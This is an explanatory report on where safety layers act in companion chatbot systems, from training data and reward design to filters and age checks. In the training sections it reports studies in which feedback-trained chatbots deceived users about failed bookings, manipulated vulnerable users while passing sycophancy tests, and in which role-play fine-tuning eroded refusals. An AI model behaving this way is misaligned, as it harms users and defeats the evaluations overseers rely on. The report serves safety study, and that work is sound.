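# Where safety measures act in companion chatbot systems

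## How a companion chatbot works and where a safeguard can act

A companion chatbot is an AI system built for a continuing social or emotional relationship with its user. It plays a character whose name and manner stay the same across conversations, and it stores details about the user. Its conversations have no set endpoint, such as a completed booking or an answered question. People use companion chatbots as friends, romantic partners, confidants and role-play partners. Some now have tens of millions of active users, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

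*The AI Side of the Human-AI Companion Relationship* (Fabes, Martin and colleagues, 2026) defines a companion chatbot as one designed mainly for companionship, or a lasting emotional relationship. The wording of statutory definitions varies. Character.AI, Replika, Chai and Nomi all meet the paper's definition. Replika gives each user one private persona, while Character.AI and Chai host characters that users write and publish for other users. *Benchmarking and Understanding Safety Risks in AI Character Platforms* (Wei, Zhang and Tyson, 2026) treats platforms with user-written characters as a separate class because a single platform may list hundreds of thousands of characters that its staff did not write.

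General assistants such as ChatGPT are not designed for companionship, but many people use them for it. Memory no longer separates the two kinds of product, since ChatGPT can also draw on past chats and saved details, as OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* explains. Estimates of how many people use chatbots for company depend heavily on the question asked. In February 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 4% of US adults used chatbots for companionship and 10% for emotional support or advice. The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) at Elon University counted any social interaction with a system like ChatGPT or Gemini and found that 27% of adult internet users had done this. In Australia, the online safety regulator's report, eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*, describes a survey of 1,950 children aged 10 to 17. It found that 79% had used an assistant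 or a companion, but only 8% had used a companion. Just over half of the 79% had done so for "companion-type purposes", which include health advice and talking about feelings, so most of the children who used chatbots for these purposes had not used a companion app.

Deaths brought these products to legislators' attention. In an April 2025 letter to Chai about the safety of young users, US senators cited the suicide of a 14-year-old boy (Senator Padilla's office, 2025). That October, after a series of suicides linked to chatbots, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal announced a bill to ban chatbots for young users (Axios, *OpenAI and Character.AI tighten safety after chatbot-linked suicides*).

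### One message through the system

Suppose a user types, "I don't want to be here any more." The user might be talking about a job, writing a story, or considering suicide. What happens next depends on a series of checks and pieces of text that the operator (the company that offers the chatbot, whether or not it trained the model) has put around the message. Each point where a safeguard can act is a safety layer.

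Some safeguards act at sign-up, when the operator obtains the user's age or a proxy for it. Age assurance covers any method of verifying, estimating or inferring how old a user is. The operator can use the result to decide which product to offer the user, or whether to offer one at all. Fortune (2025) reported that in October 2025 Character.AI announced it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 and introduce a new system to sort users into age brackets. However, the result is tied to the account, and someone other than the person whose age was assessed may be using it.

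The next part of the system is the character. On a character platform, this is a description, some tags and an opening scene, usually written by another user. The operator adds a system prompt, a standing set of instructions about role, tone and limits. Fabes and colleagues stress that a companion's name, age, gender and backstory are only text in a file that the software loads. The underlying model is the same whichever character it plays. An operator can therefore add one safety rule to every character at once. It can also reject a character before any user talks to it. *The Chai Platform's AI Safety Framework* (Lu, Korshuk and colleagues, 2023) describes running thousands of logged conversations through each new persona, scoring the replies automatically and discarding personas that did badly.

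The software then builds the model's input from the system prompt, the character description, stored memories, the new message and as much of the conversation as fits in the context window, the model's limit on input. The model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from this text. Chatting does not change the model, so the software rebuilds the input at every turn. If the user mentioned a suicide attempt three months ago and neither the memory store nor the context window contains it, the model's reply cannot take it into account. Deleting or restricting memory also has a drawback. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers, found that memory gives the relationship a shared past and makes lapses matter emotionally.

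The same software produces the messages a companion seems to send unprompted. When a timer goes off, the software instructs the model to write a check-in, so an operator can limit these messages without changing the model.

Before the model answers, an input filter may check the user's message against a list of terms or run it through a classifier, a model that sorts text into categories. The system can then let the message through, block it, or pass it to a different model or a script. An older, undated post by Replika describes sorting every message into one of five classes (safe, unsafe, romantic, insult or self-harm) and answering self-harm messages from a curated set of replies, to avoid the risk of generating a bad one. In the present example, a filter that reads only the latest message has only eight words to check.

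The model now generates its reply. In some systems, a reward model scores candidate replies to choose which one to send. An output filter then checks the text before or while the user reads it, and can catch a harmful reply to a message that looked harmless.

Blocking a chatbot's reply does not direct the user to help. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026), which tested live apps with simulated users, includes a conversation in which the platform's content filter fired but no crisis resource appeared. A crisis referral, a notice pointing to a hotline or similar service, needs its own trigger and text.

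Session limits depend on elapsed time. Character.AI told eSafety that it notified users under 18 after an hour on the service. Such a notice appears at the same time whether the user spent the hour role-playing a dragon hunt or sending messages like the one above.

User reports and human review are slow and come last, after the user has read the reply. Chai's 2023 paper describes logging all conversations so that staff could trace any reply a user had flagged. A user who welcomes a harmful reply has little reason to report it.

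### Before release, and on someone else's model

Earlier training stages shape how the model tends to reply. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection, and a safeguard can remove material from that collection. Fine-tuning then continues training on a smaller, selected dataset. Developers commonly add a reward stage, in which people compare candidate replies and a reward model learns to imitate their preferences. Further training pushes the main model towards replies that score well, so its behaviour depends heavily on what the raters liked. Replika acknowledged in its post that when users upvote replies that agree with them, the model may start agreeing too much.

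Many operators did not carry out all of these stages themselves. All four companies that eSafety questioned used a mix of models, and Replika says it combines its own language models with other companies' models and scripted dialogue. An operator that uses an outside model may not know what data it was trained on. The operator can still fine-tune the model, and in eSafety's view it can also filter messages and replies and is responsible for doing so.

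The company hosting the model may supply its own filters. *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (2026) describes an assistant for older adults (not a companion app) that runs on Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service. Azure's classifiers check inputs and outputs for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and block high-risk inputs before they reach the application. The application's designers wrote separate rules for how it should respond. Splitting safety work between companies can leave gaps. Chai told eSafety that an outside partner hosted one of its models and handled its safety mechanisms, and that the partner checked users' messages but not the model's replies.

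The table sets out the layers, with the training stages first.

| Layer | Information it works from | What it can change | Information it lacks | Who controls it when the operator rents the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training data | The text or images collected for training | The range of things the model can produce | Any actual user | The model's developer |
| Fine-tuning | A smaller set of chosen examples | The model's habits of reply | Situations absent from the examples | The developer, then the operator if it tunes further |
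| Reward model | Candidate replies and people's preferences | Which replies training favours, or which one the product sends | Later effects on the user | The developer in training; the operator if it ranks replies itself |
| Age assurance | A declared age, a document or other signals | Access, and the version of the product | Who is using the account now | The operator, partly relying on app stores |
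| Character and system prompt | The character's description and the operator's rules | Role, tone and stated limits | How a long conversation will turn out | The operator and the users who write characters |
| Memory | Stored details and past messages | What the model reads before it replies | Whatever the system did not store or has cut | The operator |
| Input filter | The user's message, sometimes with earlier turns | Whether the model answers, and what answers instead | The reply, and any context outside its input | The operator, the host or both |
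| Output filter | The model's reply, sometimes with the message | Whether the user gets the reply | What the user has left unsaid | The operator, the host or both |
| Notice or crisis referral | A signal from a filter or a term list, or a tap on a help button | The help on the user's screen | Whether the user seeks that help | The operator |
| Session limits | Time spent, sometimes the user's age | The length of use | What the conversation is about | The operator |
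| User reports and human review | Complaints and logged conversations | Bans, removals, new rules, escalation to people outside | Conversations that nobody flags or samples | The operator; the host may monitor for abuse too |

### What a detector's numbers mean

Several of these layers rely on a classifier, which usually gives each text a score. The operator sets a threshold, and the system acts on any text that scores above it. In a hypothetical set of 100 messages, 10 come from people at real risk and 90 are harmless. At one threshold, the classifier flags 17 messages, correctly flagging 8 of the 10 and wrongly flagging 9 of the 90.

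- Recall is the share of true cases that it flags: 8 of 10, or 80%.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless messages that it wrongly flags: 9 of 90, or 10%.
- Precision is the share of flagged messages that are true cases: 8 of 17, or about 47%.

Now the operator lowers the threshold without changing the classifier itself. The classifier flags all 10 true cases and 27 harmless messages. Recall rises to 100%, the false positive rate triples to 30%, and precision falls to 27% (10 of 37).

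The error rate, the share of all decisions that are wrong, can be very misleading here. At the first threshold, the classifier makes 11 mistakes in 100 decisions, two misses and nine false alarms. A classifier that never flagged anything would make only 10, all of them misses. This matters when reading companies' claims, because eSafety asked the four operators for error rates. Character.AI replied that it measured precision and recall, among other things.

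Precision falls further when true cases are rarer. If one message in 1,000 comes from someone at risk, then 100,000 messages include 100 true cases. With the original recall and false positive rate, the classifier flags 80 of those and 9,990 harmless messages, so fewer than one flag in 100 is right. An operator can accept that if a flag only displays a hotline number. Telephoning about 10,000 families to reach 80 people would be impractical, so it makes sense to set a higher threshold for escalation than for a referral.

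### Why companions are a hard case

Companion conversations are long, and a check on single messages can miss a gradual change of direction. Hengesbach and Winters (2026), in *No license required*, talked with five therapist characters on Character.AI about mental health and medication. The characters at first discouraged stopping medication abruptly, but two eventually supported the test user in coming off antidepressants under the chatbot's supervision and provided personalised plans.

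Much of the talk is also fiction, where a despairing or violent line may belong in the story. Chai told eSafety that it avoids sentiment analysis, the automatic detection of negative feeling, because it considers the technique unsuited to storytelling. But role-play is also a well-known way to get a model past its safety training. When Wei and colleagues put 5,000 deliberately difficult questions to characters on 16 platforms, 65.1% of the answers were unsafe, against 17.7% for ordinary language models. The comparison cannot separate the effect of role-play from the effect of tuning models for less restricted dialogue. It also used a fresh chat for each question, so it is weak evidence about long relationships.

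A user may have come to the app specifically to disclose feelings such as "I'm not good enough", and Replika admitted that its model occasionally generated replies that agreed with this statement. A flat refusal would avoid the bad answer but might still feel like a rejection.

Some safeguards conflict with the operator's financial interests. Hengesbach and Winters report that Character.AI shows pop-up advertisements in its free version, offers better memory in its paid version, and emails users to bring them back to conversations. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), an evaluation of five popular companion apps, found widespread game-like features and substantial "dark patterns", design tricks that steer users against their own interests. More use does not always bring more profit, because every reply costs money to generate, and 404 Media has reported that Character.AI tightened its limits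 on free users. The most valuable users to an operator are probably those attached enough to pay, and a session limit or a less agreeable character would affect them most.

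## Building safety into the model through training data, fine-tuning and reward

A model's replies depend on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Pre-training sets the weights, then fine-tuning and training on a reward change them. Because every stage alters the same weights, a later stage can undo the safety work of an earlier one. This risk is especially relevant to companion operators, who may take a model that another company has made cautious and train it further to be warm, playful or romantic.

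### Removing text before pre-training

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, built a filter to remove text related to biological weapons from pre-training data. A program first searched every document for terms on a blocklist. Documents with fewer than two of the terms, about 92% of the total, went straight into the training set. A small classifier could then select which of the rest to drop. Because the search had already cleared most documents, the classifier needed less than 1% of the computation that training took. The strictest version skipped the classifier and dropped every document with two or more of the terms.

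The researchers then trained models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered text. The filtered models did badly on questions about the removed subject, and they resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on text about it. Safeguards that developers add after pre-training usually fail within a few hundred steps. Filtering did not measurably harm the models' other abilities. The filtered models could still use the removed information if someone put it in the prompt.

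Few harms in companion conversations depend on rare knowledge of this kind. Instructions for a method of suicide are an exception, and a filter might remove some of them. But a model needs no special knowledge to tell a despairing user that they are right to despair. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in few documents, and fails for tendencies such as toxicity or going along with harmful requests. This is a hypothesis, but they also found that models another team had trained on text filtered for harm were not consistently harder to tamper with than unfiltered ones.

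Deleting unpleasant text from the training data can backfire. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, a 2025 paper, describes training a series of models on increasing amounts of toxic text. Models trained on more of it produced more toxic replies at first, but they were better at classifying toxicity, and later training reduced their toxic replies more easily. Too much toxic text may reverse the benefit. Classifying toxicity matters for companion chatbots because a model trained on nothing cruel or self-hating will presumably be worse at recognising such language in a user's message.

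Developers have alternatives to deleting whole documents from the training data. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes scoring web text for harm and rewriting harmful passages to explain what is wrong with them. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), adding invented documents about AI systems behaving well improved the model's behaviour more than removing discussion of AI systems behaving badly. Timing may also matter. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) reports benefits in ordinary use from adding safety material at the start of pre-training or a fifth of the way through.

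In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens from training data, using medicine as a test case. Their largest filtered models were as weak in medicine as unfiltered models trained with about 7,000 times less computing power. Developers could still train the filtered models how to respond when medicine came up. A companion chatbot needs this training because it has to respond properly to a user who mentions an overdose, even if it has little knowledge of pharmacology.

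*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own practice, describes removing duplicates, sexual content and sensitive personal information from the training data. It leaves detection tailored to particular harms for future work. The developer also trained a second copy of the model on safety data, then merged what the two copies had learned.

### Example replies, and what role-play training does to them

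Fine-tuning trains the model on written examples. Someone writes a user's message, such as "I don't want to be here any more", and a good reply, perhaps one that asks directly whether the user is thinking about suicide. Training adjusts the weights to make the model more likely to produce that reply, token by token. After enough examples, the model tends to reply in the same way to messages that weren't in the examples.

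Safety fine-tuning mostly leaves the model's underlying knowledge in place. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, describes evidence that this training often acts as a "wrapper", which suppresses abilities without removing them. A model that has learned to refuse questions about lethal doses probably still has the knowledge to answer them, and further training may lead it to do so again.

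*Beware of Your Po!* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured how role-play training affects refusals. The study fine-tuned 95 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, each to play one character. The original model refused 98.46% of the requests in AdvBench, a standard set of harmful instructions, while the role-play versions refused 74.78% on average. The rate fell further for more villainous characters, but it fell for friendly ones too. For example, the version playing Po, the hero of *Kung Fu Panda*, gave harmful answers in his playful tone.

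*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) collects several explanations from earlier research for why training on a character's lines would have this effect. One is that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of a reply, where a refusal normally begins. If so, a character that opens every reply with a joke or an endearment may never refuse.

Zhao and colleagues' remedy starts by finding the riskiest training examples. For each one, it measures how much more probable the reply becomes when the model has instructions to play the character, and how much more probable when the instructions also tell it to be unsafe. If the unsafe instructions produce the larger rise, the example goes into a risky subset. Training then minimises

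L = L_CE + λ·L_KL

Here L_CE falls as the model gets better at the character's lines. L_KL covers only the risky subset and rises as the model's predictions move away from the original model's. The weight λ sets how strongly training penalizes that movement. In a test on ten characters, Llama's average refusal rate over three sets of harmful requests was 95.06% before role-play training, 72.97% after ordinary role-play training and 87.08% with the remedy. Role-play scores were almost the same with and without the remedy, but they measure overlap with reference answers, which is a crude guide to whether users would enjoy the character.

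Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026), in *Learning to Stay Safe*, instead estimate the safety risk throughout fine-tuning and use the estimate to limit how much the model's weights change. They report that models with 3 to 8 billion weights stayed safe and remained competitive at their tasks. They attribute the usual trade-off between safety and task performance to training methods that do not adapt. Large commercial models may behave differently.

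The content of the training examples also affects safety. *Picky LLMs and Unreliable RMs* (2025) reports that examples in which the model states that it is an AI usually preserved its safety training, even in datasets that also contained role-play. Role-play alone usually weakened that training, though in some cases it made the Mistral and Qwen2 models safer. Having the model state that it is an AI is awkward for a companion operator because it breaks character. One compromise would be to include scenes in which the model breaks character only when the user seems to be in danger.

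### Training a warm character

In character training, a developer fine-tunes a model to keep one consistent manner without needing instructions in the prompt. The aim is to change how the model talks without changing the substance of its answers. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) tested whether training can do this.

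Researchers fine-tuned five models, from an 8-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o, on real conversations between people and chatbots, with each chatbot reply rewritten in a warmer style but with the same content. Their preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), reports using 1,617 conversations containing 3,667 pairs of messages. They then asked the original and warm versions of each model the same questions about general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine.

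The warm models made more mistakes than the original models on all four tasks. Error rates rose by 7.43 percentage points on average and by 8.6 points on medical questions. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user also expressed sadness, and was 11 points when the user stated a mistaken belief along with the question. The abstract's figure of 10 to 30 points is well above the average. In the paper's illustration, a user who feels down suggests that the Earth is flat, and the warm model sympathises and agrees.

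Fine-tuning itself did not cause the problem. When the researchers trained three of the models on the same replies rewritten in a cold style, error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower. The warm and original models refused AdvBench's harmful requests at similar rates, so an operator that tested only refusals would have missed the problem. It is a serious one for a companion chatbot because such a system routinely talks with sad users who hold false beliefs about themselves.

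Training a model on emotional conversations can also weaken its refusals of harmful requests. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (Cheung and Yang, 2026) reports results for four small open models. After training on 1,431 examples from EmpatheticDialogues, a widely used collection of emotional conversations, Qwen2.5-7B complied with 75% of harmful requests, up from 40%. Two other models also complied more often. The fourth complied slightly less often, but it had complied with 94% before training.

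Cheung and Yang then kept the source conversations the same and varied only the rewriting. Making the chatbot's replies warmer increased compliance with harmful requests in two of the four models. A second rewrite, which made the users sceptical and blunt and the replies warm but calming, reduced harmful compliance in all four models, and their replies still scored as warmer than those of the original models. It also did better on mental-health conversations than the rewrite that only added warmth. The second rewrite probably works because its examples show the model being kind and setting a limit in the same reply.

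The result needs some caution because one of the two safety tests counts any reply without the usual refusal wording as harmful. That is a poor measure of how good a refusal is. In the paper's example of success, a user asks for the best way to torture someone. The model apologises, says it is not sure what the user means, and offers to help once the user explains.

### When the reward is engagement

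The reward stage usually uses reinforcement learning, in which a reward model scores replies written by the chatbot. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the model as it was before this stage, so the chatbot keeps many of its earlier habits. This method doesn't require people to write ideal replies, but someone must define what makes a reply good, and the chatbot's behaviour then follows that definition, including any mistakes in it.

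In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Chai's researchers (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) trained a reward model for engagement, using labels based on what users did after each reply. One version counted a reply as engaging if the user sent another message. Others used star ratings or whether the user had asked for a different reply. The team used the reward model to choose among candidate replies and left training the chatbot itself on the reward for later. In live tests on the app, conversations became up to 70% longer and retention (the share of users who came back) rose by more than 30%.

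Under the first of these labels, the last reply in any conversation counts as a failure, whether it bored the user or persuaded a lonely user to stop chatting and ring a friend. A reply that keeps the user typing counts as a success, even if the user is distressed.

Safety measures do not always reduce engagement, however. Another Chai paper, Lu, Korshuk and colleagues' *Safer Conversational AI as a Source of User Delight* (2023), reports that some moderation could increase retention, while heavy-handed moderation seemed to put users off. Both papers are early work on models much weaker than today's, by a company with an interest in the results. Harm to a small number of users would also barely show up in average retention.

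An operator can include both aims in one reward:

R = E − λH

E is the engagement score, H is the harm score, and λ is the weight on harm. Suppose a user writes, "You're the only one who gets me. I'm cancelling on my sister tonight." Reply A is "Good. Nobody understands you like I do." Reply B is "I like our talks too, but go and see her. Tell me about it tomorrow." The scores here are invented.

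| Reply | E | H | R when λ = 0.2 | R when λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: encourages the user to cancel | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| B: encourages the user to go | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.58 | 0.50 |

With the low weight, A scores higher and training makes the model more possessive, while B scores higher with the high weight. The two score equally at λ = 0.6, where the 0.5 points of harm that B avoids, multiplied by the weight, equal the 0.3 points of engagement it loses. Choosing the weight therefore means deciding how much engagement to give up for a given reduction in harm, which is as much a business decision as a technical one.

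Changing the weight λ cannot correct an inaccurate harm score. A classifier that looks for threats, slurs and mentions of self-harm might give A the same 0.1 as B, and A would then score higher overall at every weight. A very high weight creates a different problem, because a reply such as "I can't discuss that", with an engagement score of 0.1 and a harm score of zero, scores higher overall than B once λ passes 5.

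### Thumbs-up from vulnerable users

Training a chatbot on thumbs-up ratings can teach it to encourage harm, even though a thumbs-up seems a better signal than conversation length because it records an opinion. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when some users approve of harmful replies. Language models played the users and rated the chatbot, and the researchers repeatedly retrained it on those ratings. In the therapy setting, users wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and approved of replies that supported them. The chatbot started as a safety-trained Llama model, but within a few rounds it was encouraging the harmful behavior.

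The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users respond like this. They gave these users backgrounds suggesting that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and described the rest as independent. The trained chatbot encouraged the vulnerable users and behaved properly with everyone else. It still did so when the explicit description of gullibility was removed, because other differences were enough to distinguish the two groups. A real companion chatbot may have months of stored personal details to draw on.

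Standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) did not detect the change. With 2% of users vulnerable, the trained model scored the same as the original. Mixing ordinary safety data into the training did little to reduce the harm, even at 75% of the data. It did improve test scores, so an operator relying on them could have concluded that the fix had worked.

The experiment shows that a chatbot can learn to encourage users to relapse even if few of them reward it for doing so. Because the users were simulated, it cannot show how many real people would reward this behaviour. Replika has admitted that upvotes may teach its model to agree too much, which suggests that the basic mechanism also operates outside simulations.

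### When users' conversations become training data

Irvine and colleagues planned to feed new conversations back into training, in what they called a "data fly-wheel". The operator collects conversations, labels the replies by how users reacted, retrains the reward model and the chatbot, releases the new version and repeats the process. Each round's data therefore comes from conversations partly shaped by the previous model. Heavy users also count for more in the training data, because Chai's dataset included each conversation once for every turn the chatbot took. A user who talked for hours contributed far more examples than one who left after two messages.

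One safeguard is to filter conversations before training on them. Williams and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini read each simulated conversation and remove those in which the chatbot behaved harmfully. They tried several versions of the filter, including one with written principles and one with a five-point harm scale. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly the best. In the therapy setting, it removed much of the openly harmful material, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline conversations that remained.

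Another of their settings was a booking service whose booking tool kept failing. Without the filter, the chatbot learned to tell users that their bookings had succeeded. With the filter, it stopped doing this but began talking users out of booking, which was harder for the filter to recognise.

Filters on training data should be reasonably good at detecting slurs, explicit sexual content, personal details and open encouragement of self-harm, because these appear in the text. They are much less likely to detect that the chatbot left out a warning, or that a user gradually stopped mentioning friends over three months of separate chats. If a filter removes every conversation about suicide, the next model gets no examples of a good answer from that data. The operator could keep the user's message and replace the reply, but somebody qualified would have to write the replacement.

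### OpenAI's retraining of ChatGPT

OpenAI paid for that kind of expertise. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes work with more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors, whose tasks included writing ideal replies, rating replies from different models and advising on the approach. OpenAI wrote detailed guides to good and bad behaviour in three areas and used them to train and evaluate the model. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says the new version was released on 3 October 2025.

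Psychiatrists and psychologists compared more than 1,800 replies from the new GPT-5 and earlier models. Automated graders scored the new and previous versions of GPT-5 on over 1,000 difficult conversations in each area. OpenAI also estimated how often replies in everyday use did not fully follow its guides.

| Area | Estimated fall in substandard replies in everyday use | Fall in undesired replies against GPT-4o, graded by clinicians | Replies meeting OpenAI's guides, graded automatically: previous GPT-5, then new |
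|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 65% | 39% | 27%, then 92% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 52% | 77%, then 91% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | About 80% | 42% | 50%, then 97% |

The clinicians' figures are the most persuasive because people with relevant training read the replies, but they are also the smallest, and their baseline is an older model, GPT-4o. The automated scores measure compliance with the same guides OpenAI used in training, so large gains there are less surprising. The estimates for everyday use cannot isolate the effect of retraining either, because OpenAI had also expanded access to crisis hotlines, started sending sensitive conversations to safer models and added reminders to take breaks.

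Clinicians agreed on whether a reply was acceptable only 71–77% of the time, so a model trained to satisfy one clinician would fail to satisfy another on roughly one reply in four. Conversations that build up slowly also remained difficult. OpenAI reported over 95% reliability in a new set of long, hard conversations, but in May 2026 it still called risk that becomes clear only over time a long-term challenge.

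The results on emotional reliance are the most relevant to companion chatbots. OpenAI trained ChatGPT to encourage contact with real people when a user prefers talking to the chatbot. A companion company could write the same training examples, but a reward based on conversation length would train the model to keep users talking to it instead.

### What an operator can do with a rented model

An operator that rents a model cannot change its pre-training, but it can choose its supplier and decide whether to fine-tune at all.

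A company that doesn't fine-tune the model for its companion chatbot has to create the character through the system prompt. The model developer's safety training then stays in the weights, although a prompt can still weaken its effect. Ibrahim and colleagues found that instructions to be warm also reduced accuracy, but the effect was smaller and less consistent than with fine-tuning.

If the operator does fine-tune, its options depend on how it gets the model. A hosted service, like the one Ibrahim and colleagues used to train GPT-4o, lets the customer supply examples but may not let it change the training method. Cheung and Yang's approach suits such a service because it changes only the examples. The methods of Zhao and colleagues and of Goel and colleagues change the training calculation itself, so in practice the operator can use them only with a model whose weights it can download. An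 operator that runs such a model on its own machines also loses any filters the host would have supplied.

For a small company with no clinicians to write or grade replies, a careful prompt on a well-trained model is probably a better choice than fine-tuning. A company that fine-tunes should repeat its safety tests after every round and include messages from sad users with mistaken beliefs as well as plainly harmful requests. The evidence is most unfavorable for training on users' ratings or conversation length, and an operator that rents a model doesn't have to do either.

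## Establishing a user's age and deciding what depends on it

Training produces a single model that all users share, so an operator that wants to treat a 15-year-old differently from a 35-year-old has to find out which of them is using the account. Adam's Law in California and companion chatbot laws in New York, Colorado and Georgia now require age checks. The most accurate methods of checking age also tend to collect the most personal information.

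### Declared ages and store ratings

The cheapest method is to ask users for their date of birth on a form and admit anyone who is old enough. This takes seconds and reveals little about the user, but a 14-year-old can get past it by choosing an earlier birth year. Companion chatbot companies still relied on it heavily in 2025. An operator can make lying slightly harder by leaving the minimum age off the form or by refusing a second attempt from someone who has just entered an age below the minimum, but neither measure detects a false date entered on the first attempt.

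A declared age is useful when a user claims to be a minor. Adults have little reason to pretend to be 15, so the claim is probably true.

An app-store rating describes the app, not the user. The developer answers questions about the app's content, and the store assigns the app a minimum age. Parents can use the phone's content restrictions to block apps rated above their child's age. This method collects no new data about anyone. But the rating doesn't block anything unless those restrictions are turned on, and even then a child may be able to open the same service in a browser.

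### The age signal from the device

California's Digital Age Assurance Act (AB 1043) moves the age question from each app to the device. Governor Newsom signed it on 13 October 2025, and Kelley Drye's *California Takes Action on Youth Online Safety* links the approach to a wider move away from age checks on individual sites, which carry data security risks. The legislature amended the act in September 2026. Under the amended text, which GovBuddy's *AB 1856* (2026) reproduces, the signal travels as follows:

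1. When someone sets up a device, the operating system asks for the age or birth date of its main user. The person answering is supposed to be an adult or the user's parent or guardian.
2. The operating system converts the answer into one of four brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over.
3. When the user downloads and opens a companion app on the device, the developer must request the bracket from the operating system or the app store. The store gets it from the operating system.
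4. The operating system or store sends the bracket through a programming interface, a standard channel between pieces of software. The app doesn't need the birth date.
5. The law now treats the developer as knowing the user's age range, even if it ignores the signal. This also applies on the developer's website if the user logs in or creates an account there from the same device.

The developer must treat the signal as the main evidence of a user's age unless it already holds "clear and convincing information" that the age is different, in which case it must go by that information. The act's examples involve ages that an account holder has supplied, such as a parent setting up a child's profile. A companion operator may also have months of chats in which a supposed adult talks about ninth-grade homework, but the act doesn't settle whether those chats would count as such information.

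The duties begin on 1 January 2027. For devices set up before then, operating systems have until 1 July 2027 to ask for the main user's age. Developers must request age signals by the same date for apps that people downloaded before 2027, if the app has been updated since the start of 2026. The attorney general can seek up to $2,500 per affected child for a negligent violation and $7,500 for an intentional one. Companies that try in good faith to comply are not liable for a wrong signal.

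The act does not require anyone to verify ages, so wrong signals will be common if people enter wrong ages. If a teenager sets up a phone with a false adult birth year, every app on it will receive the adult signal. The same will happen if a child borrows a parent's tablet, and the act imposes no liability for shared devices. The signal is still better than a form in each app, because it takes the user almost no effort, and once a parent has answered, the child cannot simply give the next app a different age.

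### Inferring age from behaviour and language

An operator can also estimate age from what it knows about an account. A model learns patterns from accounts whose owners' ages are known, such as when they log on, how they use the product and what they talk about. It then scores how likely each new account's user is to be under 18, and the operator sets a threshold. EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push* reported that Character.AI would initially judge users' ages by the type of character they chose to chat with.

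Estimating age from a user's activity requires nothing from the user unless the system flags the account. It also works after sign-up, so it can catch a minor who lied on the form. But adults and teenagers have overlapping habits. A teacher may spend the evening discussing algebra homework, and a 16-year-old may write like a 25-year-old. New accounts also provide very little evidence. All users lose some privacy, because the operator has to analyse adults' activity to decide that they are adults. Independent measurements of accuracy are scarce, so outsiders mostly rely on companies' descriptions and leaked figures.

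### Estimating age from a face, or reading it from a document

For facial estimation, the user takes a live selfie and a model estimates their age from patterns learned from other faces. The operator compares the estimate with a threshold. The check is quick, but the user needs a camera and must be willing to show their face to a company.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests age-estimation software. NIST reported that the most accurate program it tested in 2014 had an average error of 4.3 years. In the first results of a new evaluation, published in 2024, average errors in the tests focused on ages 13 to 16 ranged from about 2.5 to 5.2 years, Biometric Update reported. Even an error of 2.5 years is enough for a program to estimate that a 16-year-old is over 18.

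Retailers deal with this uncertainty by asking for identification from anyone who looks under 25, although the legal limit is lower. NIST's similar Challenge 25 test also uses a threshold of 25. In this test, a false positive is a younger person whose estimated age reaches the threshold, whereas in a system that flags minors, it is an adult. In the 2024 results, the best program had a false positive rate of 4.7% and the worst had one of 35.3%. The lowest rate in a later update was 1.7%, plus or minus one percentage point, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*.

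That is impressive progress, but the threshold keeps minors out by also stopping many adults in their late teens and early twenties. The result doesn't mean that software can tell a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old 98% of the time. For a companion app with a young adult audience, the adults it stops may be a large share of customers.

Australia's government-funded Age Assurance Technology Trial assessed more than 60 technologies from 48 vendors, including some that estimated age from hand movements, according to the Australian Government. The trial's report describes a "grey zone" of about two to three years on either side of an age limit, where estimates are less certain. The trade publication Biometric Update concluded that a service that needs to be sure its users are at least 18 should probably set its threshold at 21. At a limit of 13, the systems wrongly rejected 22% of 13-year-olds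 and 6% of 15-year-olds. Those figures don't apply directly to a limit of 18, but they show how quickly errors fall as users' ages get further from the limit.

Average error rates can also hide differences between groups. The trial reported no significant evidence of systematic disparities across skin tones, but the Guardian analysed the trial's data and found lower accuracy for people of Indigenous or south-east Asian background, according to Biometric Update's *Age assurance trial’s statement on bias called into question in data analysis*. The Free Speech Union of Australia, a campaign group, objects that the trial had no conventional peer review and that some members resigned in protest. The government therefore overstates the evidence near the age limit when it calls age assurance "practical and achievable".

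Identity documents largely avoid the grey zone because they contain a date of birth. The user photographs a passport or driver's licence, and a checking service reads the date and compares the photo with a selfie. Someone can still use a forged document or get an adult to complete the check, and some adults have no suitable document. This method also requires the most from users, who have to find the document and share their name and a photo of their face as well as their age.

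### What the error rates mean for an operator

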